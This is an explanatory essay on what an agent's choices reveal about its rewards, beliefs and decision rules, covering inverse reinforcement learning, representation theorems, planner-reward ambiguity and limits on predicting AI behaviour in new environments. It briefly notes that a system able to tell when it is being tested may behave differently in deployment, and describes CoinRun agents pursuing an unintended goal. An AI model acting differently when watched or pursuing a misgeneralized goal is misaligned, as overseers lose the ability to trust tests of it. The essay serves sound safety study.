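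With noisy agents, policies from two environments are often enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different transitions or discounts. If the environments differ in the right way, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. The known noise also fixes the reward's scale.

For example, the three rewards in the last table all predict the same behaviour at a discount of 0.9. At a discount of 0.5, the first still predicts that the agent will move from A to B 80% of the time and stay in B 90% of the time, but the second predicts more than 99.9% for both, and the third predicts about 72% and 85%.

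*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With n situations, there are 2n unknown values, n for each agent. Both agents have the same reward, so for every situation and action, the formula for r must give the same answer with either agent's policy and values. These constraints form a system of linear equations, and the environments pass the test exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount differs, the condition is that the actions vary enough in where they lead. Rooms A and B pass because staying and moving lead to different rooms.

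A deadline can take the place of a second environment. At the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and any known terminal reward, while its earlier choices also reflect what comes later. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which comparing the last-step choices with the earlier ones identifies a reward that doesn't change over time. For an agent that starts in A, a two-step task is enough.

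Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward when part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If that part is the weather, for example, a bonus for every sunny day would never affect any decision, so we can't tell whether the agent receives one. In the same way, we couldn't tell from the wife's bets how much she valued her husband's recovery itself. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general problem in terms of potentials. Two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

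Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. The two environments pass the test however slight that effect is, but when it is very small, the agent's choices matter so little that even a badly wrong reward makes both observed policies nearly optimal. An agent trained on that reward can perform very poorly in a third environment where its choices do matter.

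Adding environments works much like adding acts in Savage's theorem. Each environment is a menu of policies, and each policy is a gamble over sequences, so a new environment can distinguish rewards that the old one couldn't. Two environments can be enough, whereas Savage's theorem needs infinitely many acts, because discounted sums leave only a few unknown numbers and the transition probabilities are already known.

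But the agent must have the same reward in both environments and choose a suitable policy for each. A driver on unfamiliar roads or a mouse in a new maze may roughly meet both conditions after some practice. A trained system is a harder case because its policy may not adapt to new transitions, and if its makers retrain it, the new policy may reflect a different reward.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use?

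Whether we need a unique reward depends on what we want to do with it. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity each kind of data leaves about the reward with the ambiguity that is acceptable for each use. The data are good enough for a use if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. The table assumes unlimited data from one environment.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find a best policy there? |
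|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every situation | anything that keeps the same actions optimal | yes |
| Noisy policy, known noise | shaping and S′-redistribution | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences, known noise | shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards of unreachable steps | yes |
| Choices between gambles over whole sequences | the same, plus the scale | yes |
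| Noiseless ranking of whole sequences | at least the same, plus the scale | not always |

The comparisons in the lower rows are a popular way to teach a machine a reward function, by repeatedly showing a person two sequences of behaviour and asking which is better. Noise in the answers helps here as well, because a perfectly consistent ranking gives only the order of the sequences, which may not be enough to choose between policies with random results.

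Comparisons of short fragments reveal the most. If they are noisy in a known way, they determine every reward except those of impossible steps. Comparing a single step into B with a single step spent staying there is enough to tell our first two rewards apart, since the first gives 0 for entering and 1 for staying, while the second gives 9 for entering and 0 for staying. A policy never reveals this preference, because the agent can stay in B only if it has already entered or started there.

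A noisy policy reveals enough about its reward to compare any two policies in the same environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between them is the same under every reward that fits the noisy policy. In the two-room world, staying in B is worth 10 more than moving to A for good, whether the two values are 10 and 0 or 0 and −10.

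Finding good routes on a familiar road network doesn't require knowing whether drivers enjoy a scenic road or dislike the alternative. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward which reproduces drivers' current routes may not predict how they would respond to tolls or road closures. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards attached to transitions. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose a reward that fits the old data and gives each action any expected reward we like. Attaching rewards to situations and actions avoids this problem, but potential shaping can then change the best policy, as it did for the agent that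 left B to push at a locked door.

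## Can choices show what rule a system decides by?

Every method so far assumes a decision rule, such as maximising expected utility or a discounted sum of rewards. If we don't know the rule either, the same choices fit many more combinations of beliefs, values and rules. In some of these, the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave a simple example in 2000, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Take an agent with Savage's probability p and utility function u, and describe its beliefs with a different number,

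b(E) = 9 · p(E) + 1.

An impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. The cook who was 80% sure his egg was good now believes to degree 8.2 that it is good and to degree 2.8 that it is rotten. These degrees add up to 11, but he believes to degree 10 that the egg is one or the other, so they are not probabilities.

We then change the rule to match. Instead of maximising expected utility, the cook maximises

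V(f) = Σ [b(s) − 1] · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Since b(s) − 1 is nine times p(s), V is nine times the expected utility. V is 77.4 for the saucer, 72 for the bowl and 57.6 for throwing the egg away, compared with expected utilities of 8.6, 8.0 and 6.4. Both descriptions rank every pair of acts the same way, so no choice can be evidence for one over the other. Savage's uniqueness result still holds, but it shows only that one *probability* fits an agent who maximises *expected utility*.

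Other rescalings distort beliefs more than this one, which could be seen as a mere change of units. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, replace p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.8 into 3, 0.99 into 98 and certainty into infinity. Events stay in the same order, and a suitable rule again reproduces the preferences. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda regards all such descriptions as different notations for one state of mind, so that only the order of an agent's beliefs is real. They object that we could then never say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. Most people would take longer to choose between bets on George W. Bush and on Dick Cheney being an alien than between bets on Bush being an alien and on 2 + 2 = 4. The natural explanation is that their confidence differs more between the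 second pair of claims.

This objection seems weaker for an agent with Savage's rich ranking. Whatever scale we use for the cook's beliefs, his bets show that he considers a good egg about as likely as getting any one of 819 of the 1,024 toss sequences. "Much more likely" can then mean "more likely by many sequences". It is still unclear whether the cook's thinking involves anything like a probability. *Realism and representations in decision theory* treats this as a problem for realists, who need to say when two such representations describe different psychologies and when they describe the same psychology in different notation.

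### Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we can't use representation theorems to find out what an agent believes and desires. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller who never gets tired, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences between acts unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he keeps choosing to protect her. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

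To rule out such cases, we need an assumption that connects the theorem's numbers to the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such assumption is adequate. If it is a factual claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they enjoy a proportionally large discount, but if we explain every odd choice like this, "utility" becomes whatever is left of preference once we have subtracted belief. A more modest claim is that people *would* have the theorem's probabilities and utilities if they satisfied its postulates. But nobody has ever observed such people, so there is no evidence for this claim.

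The alternative is to define "belief" and "utility" as the theorem's numbers. People who violate the postulates would then have no beliefs or utilities, and advice to maximise expected utility would be pointless, because anyone who has beliefs and utilities would already be following it.

### Is expected utility the best explanation?

One reply is that we should accept the simplest or most illuminating description that fits. Zynda's rule puts beliefs on a scale that starts at 1 and then subtracts the 1 before using them, which seems pointless. The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1993 that an attribution of beliefs and utilities is correct if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person's preferences. He thought that if an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, that representation is the best interpretation, because it shows the agent as having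 good reasons for its choices.

The reply works well against Zynda's example, where the choice between the rules arguably matters little. It works less well when the competing rules describe really different agents, like the risk-neutral agent and the risk-averse optimist who agreed on the value of every act. For actual people, the appeal to explanatory power may favor a rival to expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that cumulative prospect theory, which lets people weight probabilities unevenly, predicts human choices better than expected utility does.

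Functionalists reply differently. They hold that a belief or desire is whatever state plays a certain role, largely that of producing choices. On a strong version of this view, all of an agent's dispositions to choose together determine its beliefs and desires. On that version, a state that reliably leads Holmes to protect Irene Adler can't be a desire to harm her, so the story about his injury describes something impossible.

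In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) is sympathetic to functionalism and notes that it doesn't depend on expected utility. Many other rules, including cumulative prospect theory, have representation theorems that a functionalist could use instead. But the functionalist must choose a rule before applying its theorem, and Elliott stresses that any uniqueness result holds only relative to that choice.

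Elliott also doubts that choices alone determine an agent's beliefs. Savage's theorem assigns no probability to "I will eat dinner tomorrow", because whether I eat depends partly on my own choices, but I can be confident that I will. Something other than my preferences between acts, such as the evidence I have seen, must therefore help determine how confident I am. Elliott sees no reason why the same information shouldn't also help determine my beliefs about events to which the theorem does assign probabilities.

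### Planners and rewards

Not knowing the decision rule creates a more practical problem for trained systems and the people they are meant to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching what he does, without first assuming that he is rational. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner returns the observed policy when given that reward function.

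Recall the agent in the two-room world that always goes to room B and stays there. Here are some compatible pairs.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: returns the best policy | 1 for each step spent staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| Anti-rational: returns the worst policy | −1 for each step spent staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| Indifferent: returns "go to B and stay" for any reward | 0 for everything |
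| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving when in A and for staying when in B, otherwise 0 |

Four different agents could all choose B. The first likes B. The second hates B but always chooses the option it likes least. The third has no preferences, and the fourth is rewarded for whatever it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward and any policy, we can choose the indifferent planner, which returns that policy whatever the reward is. So unless we assume something about the planner, we can't infer anything about the reward from behaviour.

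Observing the agent in more environments doesn't show which rule it uses, though it did help when we knew the rule. If we lock room B and the agent goes to C instead of A, it must prefer C to A if it is rational, or A to C if it is anti-rational. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy in every situation, so there is no more behaviour to observe.

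Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly a machine could serve the person if it guessed the wrong reward. Suppose the machine can decide where the agent in room B will live, and knows only that the reward is either the first or the second in the table. With a discount of 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 10 under the first reward and −10 under the second, while leaving for good is worth 0 under both. Whether the machine keeps the agent in B or makes it leave, it could lose 10 compared with the best it could have done. Tossing a coin once to decide gives an expected loss of 5 under either reward. In general, a policy's losses under a reward and its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half of that gap or more. This also follows from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite.

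### Does Occam's razor help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring simpler hypotheses, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, even though it seems far-fetched. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the cook's behaviour in every situation has a million lines. Any compatible pair also reproduces his behaviour if we add, say, ten lines that run the planner on the reward. So no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,990 lines, because adding those ten lines would then give a program for his behaviour shorter than a million lines.

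We can build the indifferent pair by adding ten lines to the million-line program, so that the planner ignores the reward and does what the program outputs, and setting the reward to zero. This pair is at most 20 lines longer than the simplest possible pair. The greedy pair is nearly as easy to build, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the program outputs. We can also turn any sensible pair into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward. So we can't use simplicity to determine whether the cook likes or hates omelettes.

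Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that a *reasonable* pair, one that fits human judgements about when people are being irrational, is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, and the person's behaviour doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of the bias in each choice. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's problem in 1974, the respondents gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

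The conjecture seems plausible for people but less so for some machines. The shortest description of a chess program may well be "search ahead for checkmate", which is a sensible planner with a sensible reward. The indifferent version would have to copy both into its planner and add a few lines. But even here, describing the program as maximizing a reward for winning is barely simpler than describing it as minimizing a reward that is lowest for winning.

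### Other measures of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant that their result is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of lines, but they would already have to know which pair is the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward or running a planner, are short to write. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, so the result is not fully formal.

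A subtler version of the objection is that a small difference in program length could still decide between the cook who likes omelettes and the cook who hates them. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its program, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But the result would then depend on accidents of the programming language, such as whether it has a shorter command for finding a maximum than for finding a minimum. Relying on such an accident would mean assuming, without saying so, that people try to get what they want.

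We could also count running time. Armstrong and Mindermann examine two measures that combine length and running time, and show that the indifferent pair still does well on both, because its planner doesn't use the reward and takes about as long as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slow if it has to run the whole policy again for each action it evaluates, but it also does well if its planner can read the reward's source code, find the policy inside and run it just once.

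Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but a pair that combines them, using the indifferent one in some situations and the greedy one in others, can still meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann make it hard to believe that simplicity alone could succeed, especially at telling a reward from its negative, though they don't prove that every measure of complexity fails.

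They conclude that we need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't learn these from behaviour. They call them normative assumptions. People who judge each other's motives must already share some of them, or they wouldn't agree as often as they do.

### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a rule, such as the noisy one from the last section, and hope it is close enough. Some errors do no harm. For example, if we assume twice as much noise as there is, we infer rewards that are twice as large, which doesn't change which policy is best.

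Other errors in the assumed rule are more serious. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a very small error in the discount can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two-room world shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's discount is really 0.89, but we assume it is 0.9. Potential shaping can turn the first reward in the table into the following reward, which fits the agent's behaviour perfectly if the discount is 0.9.

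| Step | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 |
| Move from A to B | −900 |
| Stay in B | 101 |
| Move from B to A | 1,000 |

At a discount of 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 101/(1 − 0.9) = 1,010. Moving from A to B gives a reward of −900, so the move is worth 0.9 × 1,010 − 900 = 9, and the agent goes. At 0.89, staying in B is worth only about 918. Moving there from A is worth 0.89 × 918 − 900, or about −83, so the agent would do better to stay in A. If it starts in B, it should leave and collect the 1,000. If we used this reward function to advise the agent, we would recommend the opposite of what it prefers.

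This is an extreme case, and most methods would choose a reward with smaller numbers. For instance, if we assume that the reward for staying is zero in both rooms, the reward we infer leads to the right advice at both discounts. But the agent's behaviour doesn't show that this assumption is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that systematic mistakes also distort the inference if we assume that mistakes are random noise. For example, someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening will look as if he is getting what he wants.

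### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

So far, the observer has known how the environment works and assumed that the agent knows it too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop this assumption as well in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we explain what a system does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever is going on inside it. They ask which beliefs and goals we can consistently attribute to a system given only a complete description of how it would respond to any inputs.

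They attribute to the system an imaginary environment, called a teleo-environment, which need not resemble its real surroundings. This environment receives the system's actions, sends back inputs, and at each step produces a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imaginary environment describes both what the system "believes" about the world and what it is "trying" to do, and we can't easily separate the two.

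Every system has at least one such interpretation, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is impossible. A stricter interpretation requires an environment in which *only* the observed behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the system is deterministic. If a random system's behaviour is optimal, the deterministic behaviours it mixes are optimal too, so it can't be the only optimal one. For a deterministic system, we can choose an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. This interpretation attributes to a thermostat the belief that it can succeed only by switching the heating on and off exactly as it does.

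So having such an interpretation can't show that a system is an agent, and the interpretation is far from unique. McGregor and colleagues say that very different environments can fit the same system, and that no simple transformation seems to connect them, as one does for Savage's utility functions.

The beliefs we attribute may also change unexpectedly. Suppose that with probability 0.9 a system succeeds at its first step and enters environment X, where pressing a red button would bring success again. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, where it needs to press a blue button. It can't tell which has happened. It only needs to succeed once, so it should press the blue button, since the red one works only if it has already succeeded. An observer who sees only this choice might conclude that the system thinks it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues show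 that we can always attribute beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, as long as the system also updates as if it had not yet succeeded. This doesn't always hold for systems with limited memory.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine which of the permissible attributions is more natural or useful. Dennett thought the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others, and the theory can't yet express this difference. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute.

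### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we may learn more from how a system reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he had those cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose.

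If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but this would settle the question only if we assumed that she tries to get what she wants.

Reading the code also requires assuming that a variable named "chance of winning" really represents Alice's chance of winning. The quantities inside a brain, and most of those inside a trained network, have no such names, so an observer first has to find out what they represent.

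## How far does behaviour in one environment fix behaviour in another?

Suppose we know that a system maximises expected utility, and we can see how much utility it gets. We may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because we don't know what it expects to happen there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much we can infer from its past behaviour.

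Bellot and colleagues describe the system's beliefs with a causal model. A causal model has a set of variables and a rule for each one that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule and leaves the others unchanged. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine needn't make a fire more likely (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). We can't learn this from records of how often smoke and fire occur together, but a causal model includes it. Bellot and colleagues use the model only to describe the system's behaviour, and make no claim about how the system works inside.

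A system is *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts the probability of every result of each decision it could make there. It may be reasonable to assume this of a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. But two systems grounded in the same environment can still predict different effects for the same intervention.

### One set of records, two recommendations

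In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which is either high or low, and on hidden factors such as fitness. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The AI's makers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure high. The table shows which treatments work for each type, and two models of what would happen with the second drug.

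| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | Works without the second drug | Works with it, first model | Works with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | A | A | A |
| 2 | low | A | neither | B |
| 3 | low | B | A | B |
| 4 | high | both | both | both |
| 5 | low | neither | A | B |
| Recover with A | | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Recover with B | | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the second drug, so an AI with either model is grounded and prefers A. When the second drug is present, an AI with the first model still prefers A, but one with the second model prefers B. We cannot tell which model the AI has from a record of its work so far, however long that record is.

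### Why we can't rule out either treatment

The records still limit what the AI can expect from each treatment. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already high. A cures all of them, or 40% of all patients, and B cures half of them, or 20% of all patients. The other 60% have never had high blood pressure, so the AI may believe that either treatment would cure anywhere from none to all of them if they did. It must therefore expect A to cure between 40% and 100% of patients, and B between 20% and 80%.

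Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utilities, according to the AI's model. If a recovery is worth 1, the gap in favour of A is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of B is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. We could rule out B only if the first bound were positive, and A only if the second were. No analysis of the same data could tighten either bound, because some model that fits the data attains each one. The second model in the table has a gap of −0.4 in favour of A. A model in which A cures every patient whose blood pressure was low, and B cures none of them, has a gap of −0.8 in favour of B.

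In general, we can rule out B exactly when

P_A(high, recovers) + P_B(high, doesn't recover) > 1,

where P_A and P_B are the observed probabilities under each treatment. Here the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither term can be larger than the share of patients who already have high blood pressure. So unless more than half of them do, no difference between the treatments is large enough. With the cure rates in the example, the share would have to be more than two thirds.

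The formula also requires the results of both treatments, so the AI must have tried B sometimes, perhaps while it was still learning. If it had always given A, its records wouldn't contain P_B.

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. Suppose no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's model reflects this. Patients whose blood pressure we raise should then respond like those who already had high blood pressure. A would cure all of them and B would cure half, so we could predict that the AI will choose A. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind helps. Records from several environments also help. For example, if the new environment will change both blood pressure and diet, an experiment that changes only one of them can narrow the bounds.

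### Weaker assumptions, looser bounds

A real AI's beliefs about its training environment won't be perfectly accurate. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider an AI whose probability for any event may be wrong by up to 0.1. They sample many distributions within this margin and find lower bounds of −0.55 and −0.88. (Sampling slightly understates the effect. Calculated exactly, the bounds are −0.6 and −0.9.)

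The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the utility we measure. Suppose we measure recovery with a blood test, but the AI judges health by its own criterion. It counts at least 90% of the patients who test healthy as healthy, and we assume nothing about how it classifies those who test ill. In the worst case for A, the AI counts only 90% of the 40% who test healthy after A, or 36% of all patients, but counts every patient as healthy after B. The gap is then 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

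| What we assume about the AI | Gap in favour of A is at least | Gap in favour of B is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| Grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounded to within 0.1 (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded, with a proxy that agrees on 90% of healthy results | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the AI can't reliably distinguish between options with similar utilities, a utility gap has to exceed some positive threshold before we can rule anything out.

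So far, the AI has known exactly what will change. Suppose we tell it only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues prove that we then cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour, whatever that was, and that every preference gap can be as low as −1. For example, the change might give all patients the opposite of their usual blood pressure. Nobody has seen how any of them respond to treatment at that level, so the AI may believe that A would cure everyone and B nobody, or the reverse. Real deployments often differ from tests in ways that nobody has listed, and if a system can tell whether it is being tested, that is one more difference.

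Some information about the new patients can tighten the bounds. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, instead of 40%, but nobody knows why the rate is higher. For patients with high blood pressure, the gap in favour of A is then at least −0.55. The lower bound on the gap in favour of B stays at −1.

### Does the AI think it is being fair?

Bellot and colleagues also ask what behaviour reveals about whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. They adapt a 2017 proposal by Matt Kusner and co-authors, in which a decision is fair to someone if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose an AI grants loans, and 70% of one group's applicants at a certain income repay. The AI may believe that all of these people would have repaid had they belonged to the other group, or that none would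 have, so the difference in expected utility could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so we can never conclude from an AI's behaviour that it intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair by its own beliefs. The result concerns only what the AI believes would have happened, so we can still see from its records whether it rejects one group more often.

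An AI's beliefs about harm are easier to infer. The medical AI harms a patient by giving A if the patient would have recovered only with B. B cures 40% of patients without the second drug, so a grounded AI can't believe that giving A harms more than 40% of them, though it may believe that giving A harms none.

### Watching an agent in every altered environment

We can learn much more from an agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and makes the room colder. The thermostat works only as long as its surroundings stay the same, so we have no reason to think it has any information about them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which copes with enough changes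 in its environment must have learned a causal model, in the sense that we could reconstruct one from its policy.

The agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect its environment, and we know its utility function. We can make any *local* intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant. We can also hide some of the agent's inputs or choose between interventions at random. We tell the agent what we have done, including the probabilities, and it responds with a policy. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own.

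Suppose we want to know how likely the agent thinks an egg is to be good if the fridge is off. The agent can break the egg into the bowl, with a utility of 10 if it is good and 0 if it is rotten, or throw it away, with a utility of 6 or 8. It should use the bowl if the egg is more than two thirds likely to be good. When we switch the fridge off, it throws the egg away. We now leave the egg alone with probability q and otherwise replace it with a good one. If the agent is indifferent when q is 0.5, and g is its probability that an egg is good with the fridge off, then

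0.5 × g + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3,

so g is 1/3. With the fridge on, the agent uses the bowl, so we replace some eggs with rotten ones instead. If it is now indifferent when we leave the egg alone with probability 0.75, its probability of a good egg is (2/3)/0.75 = 8/9. So according to the agent's model, the fridge affects the egg.

Richens and Everitt repeat this measurement for each variable while holding the others fixed. If the agent has no regret, they recover the causal links and probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. If it has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. The theorem also excludes some rare environments in which a variable never affects the best decision. For example, one variable might change how widely another varies without changing its average. An agent could ignore such a variable and still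 do well, as Savage's agent can ignore null states.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the medical example, because it assumes far more data. To apply it there, we would have to watch the AI treat patients whose blood pressure we had fixed at the high level, and we would then already know which treatment it prefers. The reconstructed model is more useful for cases outside the tests, where we can use it to work out what would be best under interventions that aren't local, or for an agent with a different utility function.

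Levine notes that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents the model internally. In the egg example, we could measure the two-thirds threshold without using the utilities, by swapping in good and rotten eggs in known proportions. We would still have to assume a decision rule.

The theorem also assumes we can look up the agent's exact policy under any intervention. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments we need if each one shows only one action.

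Levine describes a result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel about agents whose decisions do affect their environment and that can pursue many different multi-step goals. The environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from these agents' policies, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n steps. This holds even if the agents usually fail. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites another paper on the subject, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

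### Preferences between interventions

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) derives a causal model from an agent's preferences, much as Savage derived probabilities. The agent ranks interventions such as "switch the fridge off", and conditional ones such as "if the egg is good, switch the fridge off, and otherwise replace the egg". Suppose that, in some fully described situation, the agent is indifferent between only switching the fridge off and also replacing the egg with a rotten one. This suggests that it expects the egg to go bad if the fridge is off.

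Five axioms make such indifferences consistent with one another. One is a cancellation condition, similar to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's, which rules out rankings of events that no probability can represent. Another requires that setting a variable to the value it already has makes no difference, and a third rules out causal cycles. A ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when some causal model, probability and utility function together represent it.

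The causal model is unique if the agent's indifferences always determine a single value for each variable, but they may not. A cook who doesn't care about eggs is indifferent to the swap whatever he believes about fridges, so we can't infer those beliefs from his indifference.

Halpern and Piermont don't claim that the probability and utility are unique. Utility in their theory can depend on background conditions that nobody can change, such as the weather. As with state-dependent utility, we can therefore rescale the utilities under each condition and adjust that condition's probability to compensate, without changing the predicted choices.

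Their variables have finitely many values, so they don't need Savage's infinitely many states, but the agent still has to rank a great many options. Suppose the variables are the weather, the fridge and the egg, with two values each, which gives eight full descriptions of the situation. We can leave the fridge alone or set it to either value, and likewise the egg, so there are nine basic interventions. A conditional intervention assigns one of the nine to each description, so there are 9⁸ = 43,046,721 of them. An experimenter could in principle carry these out, unlike Savage's act of making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg.

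| Result | Behaviour it requires | What we learn |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | a ranking of all acts over infinitely many states | a probability, and a utility function up to scale |
| Halpern and Piermont | a ranking of all conditional interventions on finitely many variables | a causal model, if indifference doesn't hide part of it |
| Richens and Everitt | low regret under every mixture of local interventions, with known utility | a causal model, approximately |
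| Bellot and colleagues | the results of every decision in one environment, with known utility | bounds on preferences in other environments |

A test programme for a real system would fall between the last two rows. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with a smaller set of changes would still reveal part of its causal model.

### Coins and walls

An experiment with a simple video game had already shown that behaviour in one environment can be a poor guide to behaviour in another. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so "reach the coin" and "go right" led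 to the same behaviour and the same reward in every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, agents would miss it and carry on to the end of the level.

An observer who knew the reward and had watched every training run still couldn't have predicted this from the records. The coin had always been in the same place, so if we treat a whole level as one decision, the lower bound on every preference gap is −1. It also isn't clear whether the agent had the wrong goal or the wrong belief. It may have wanted to reach the wall, or wanted the reward and "believed" that it would get it there.

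More varied training reduced the problem. In the original experiments, agents were less likely to ignore the coin if it had been placed randomly more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

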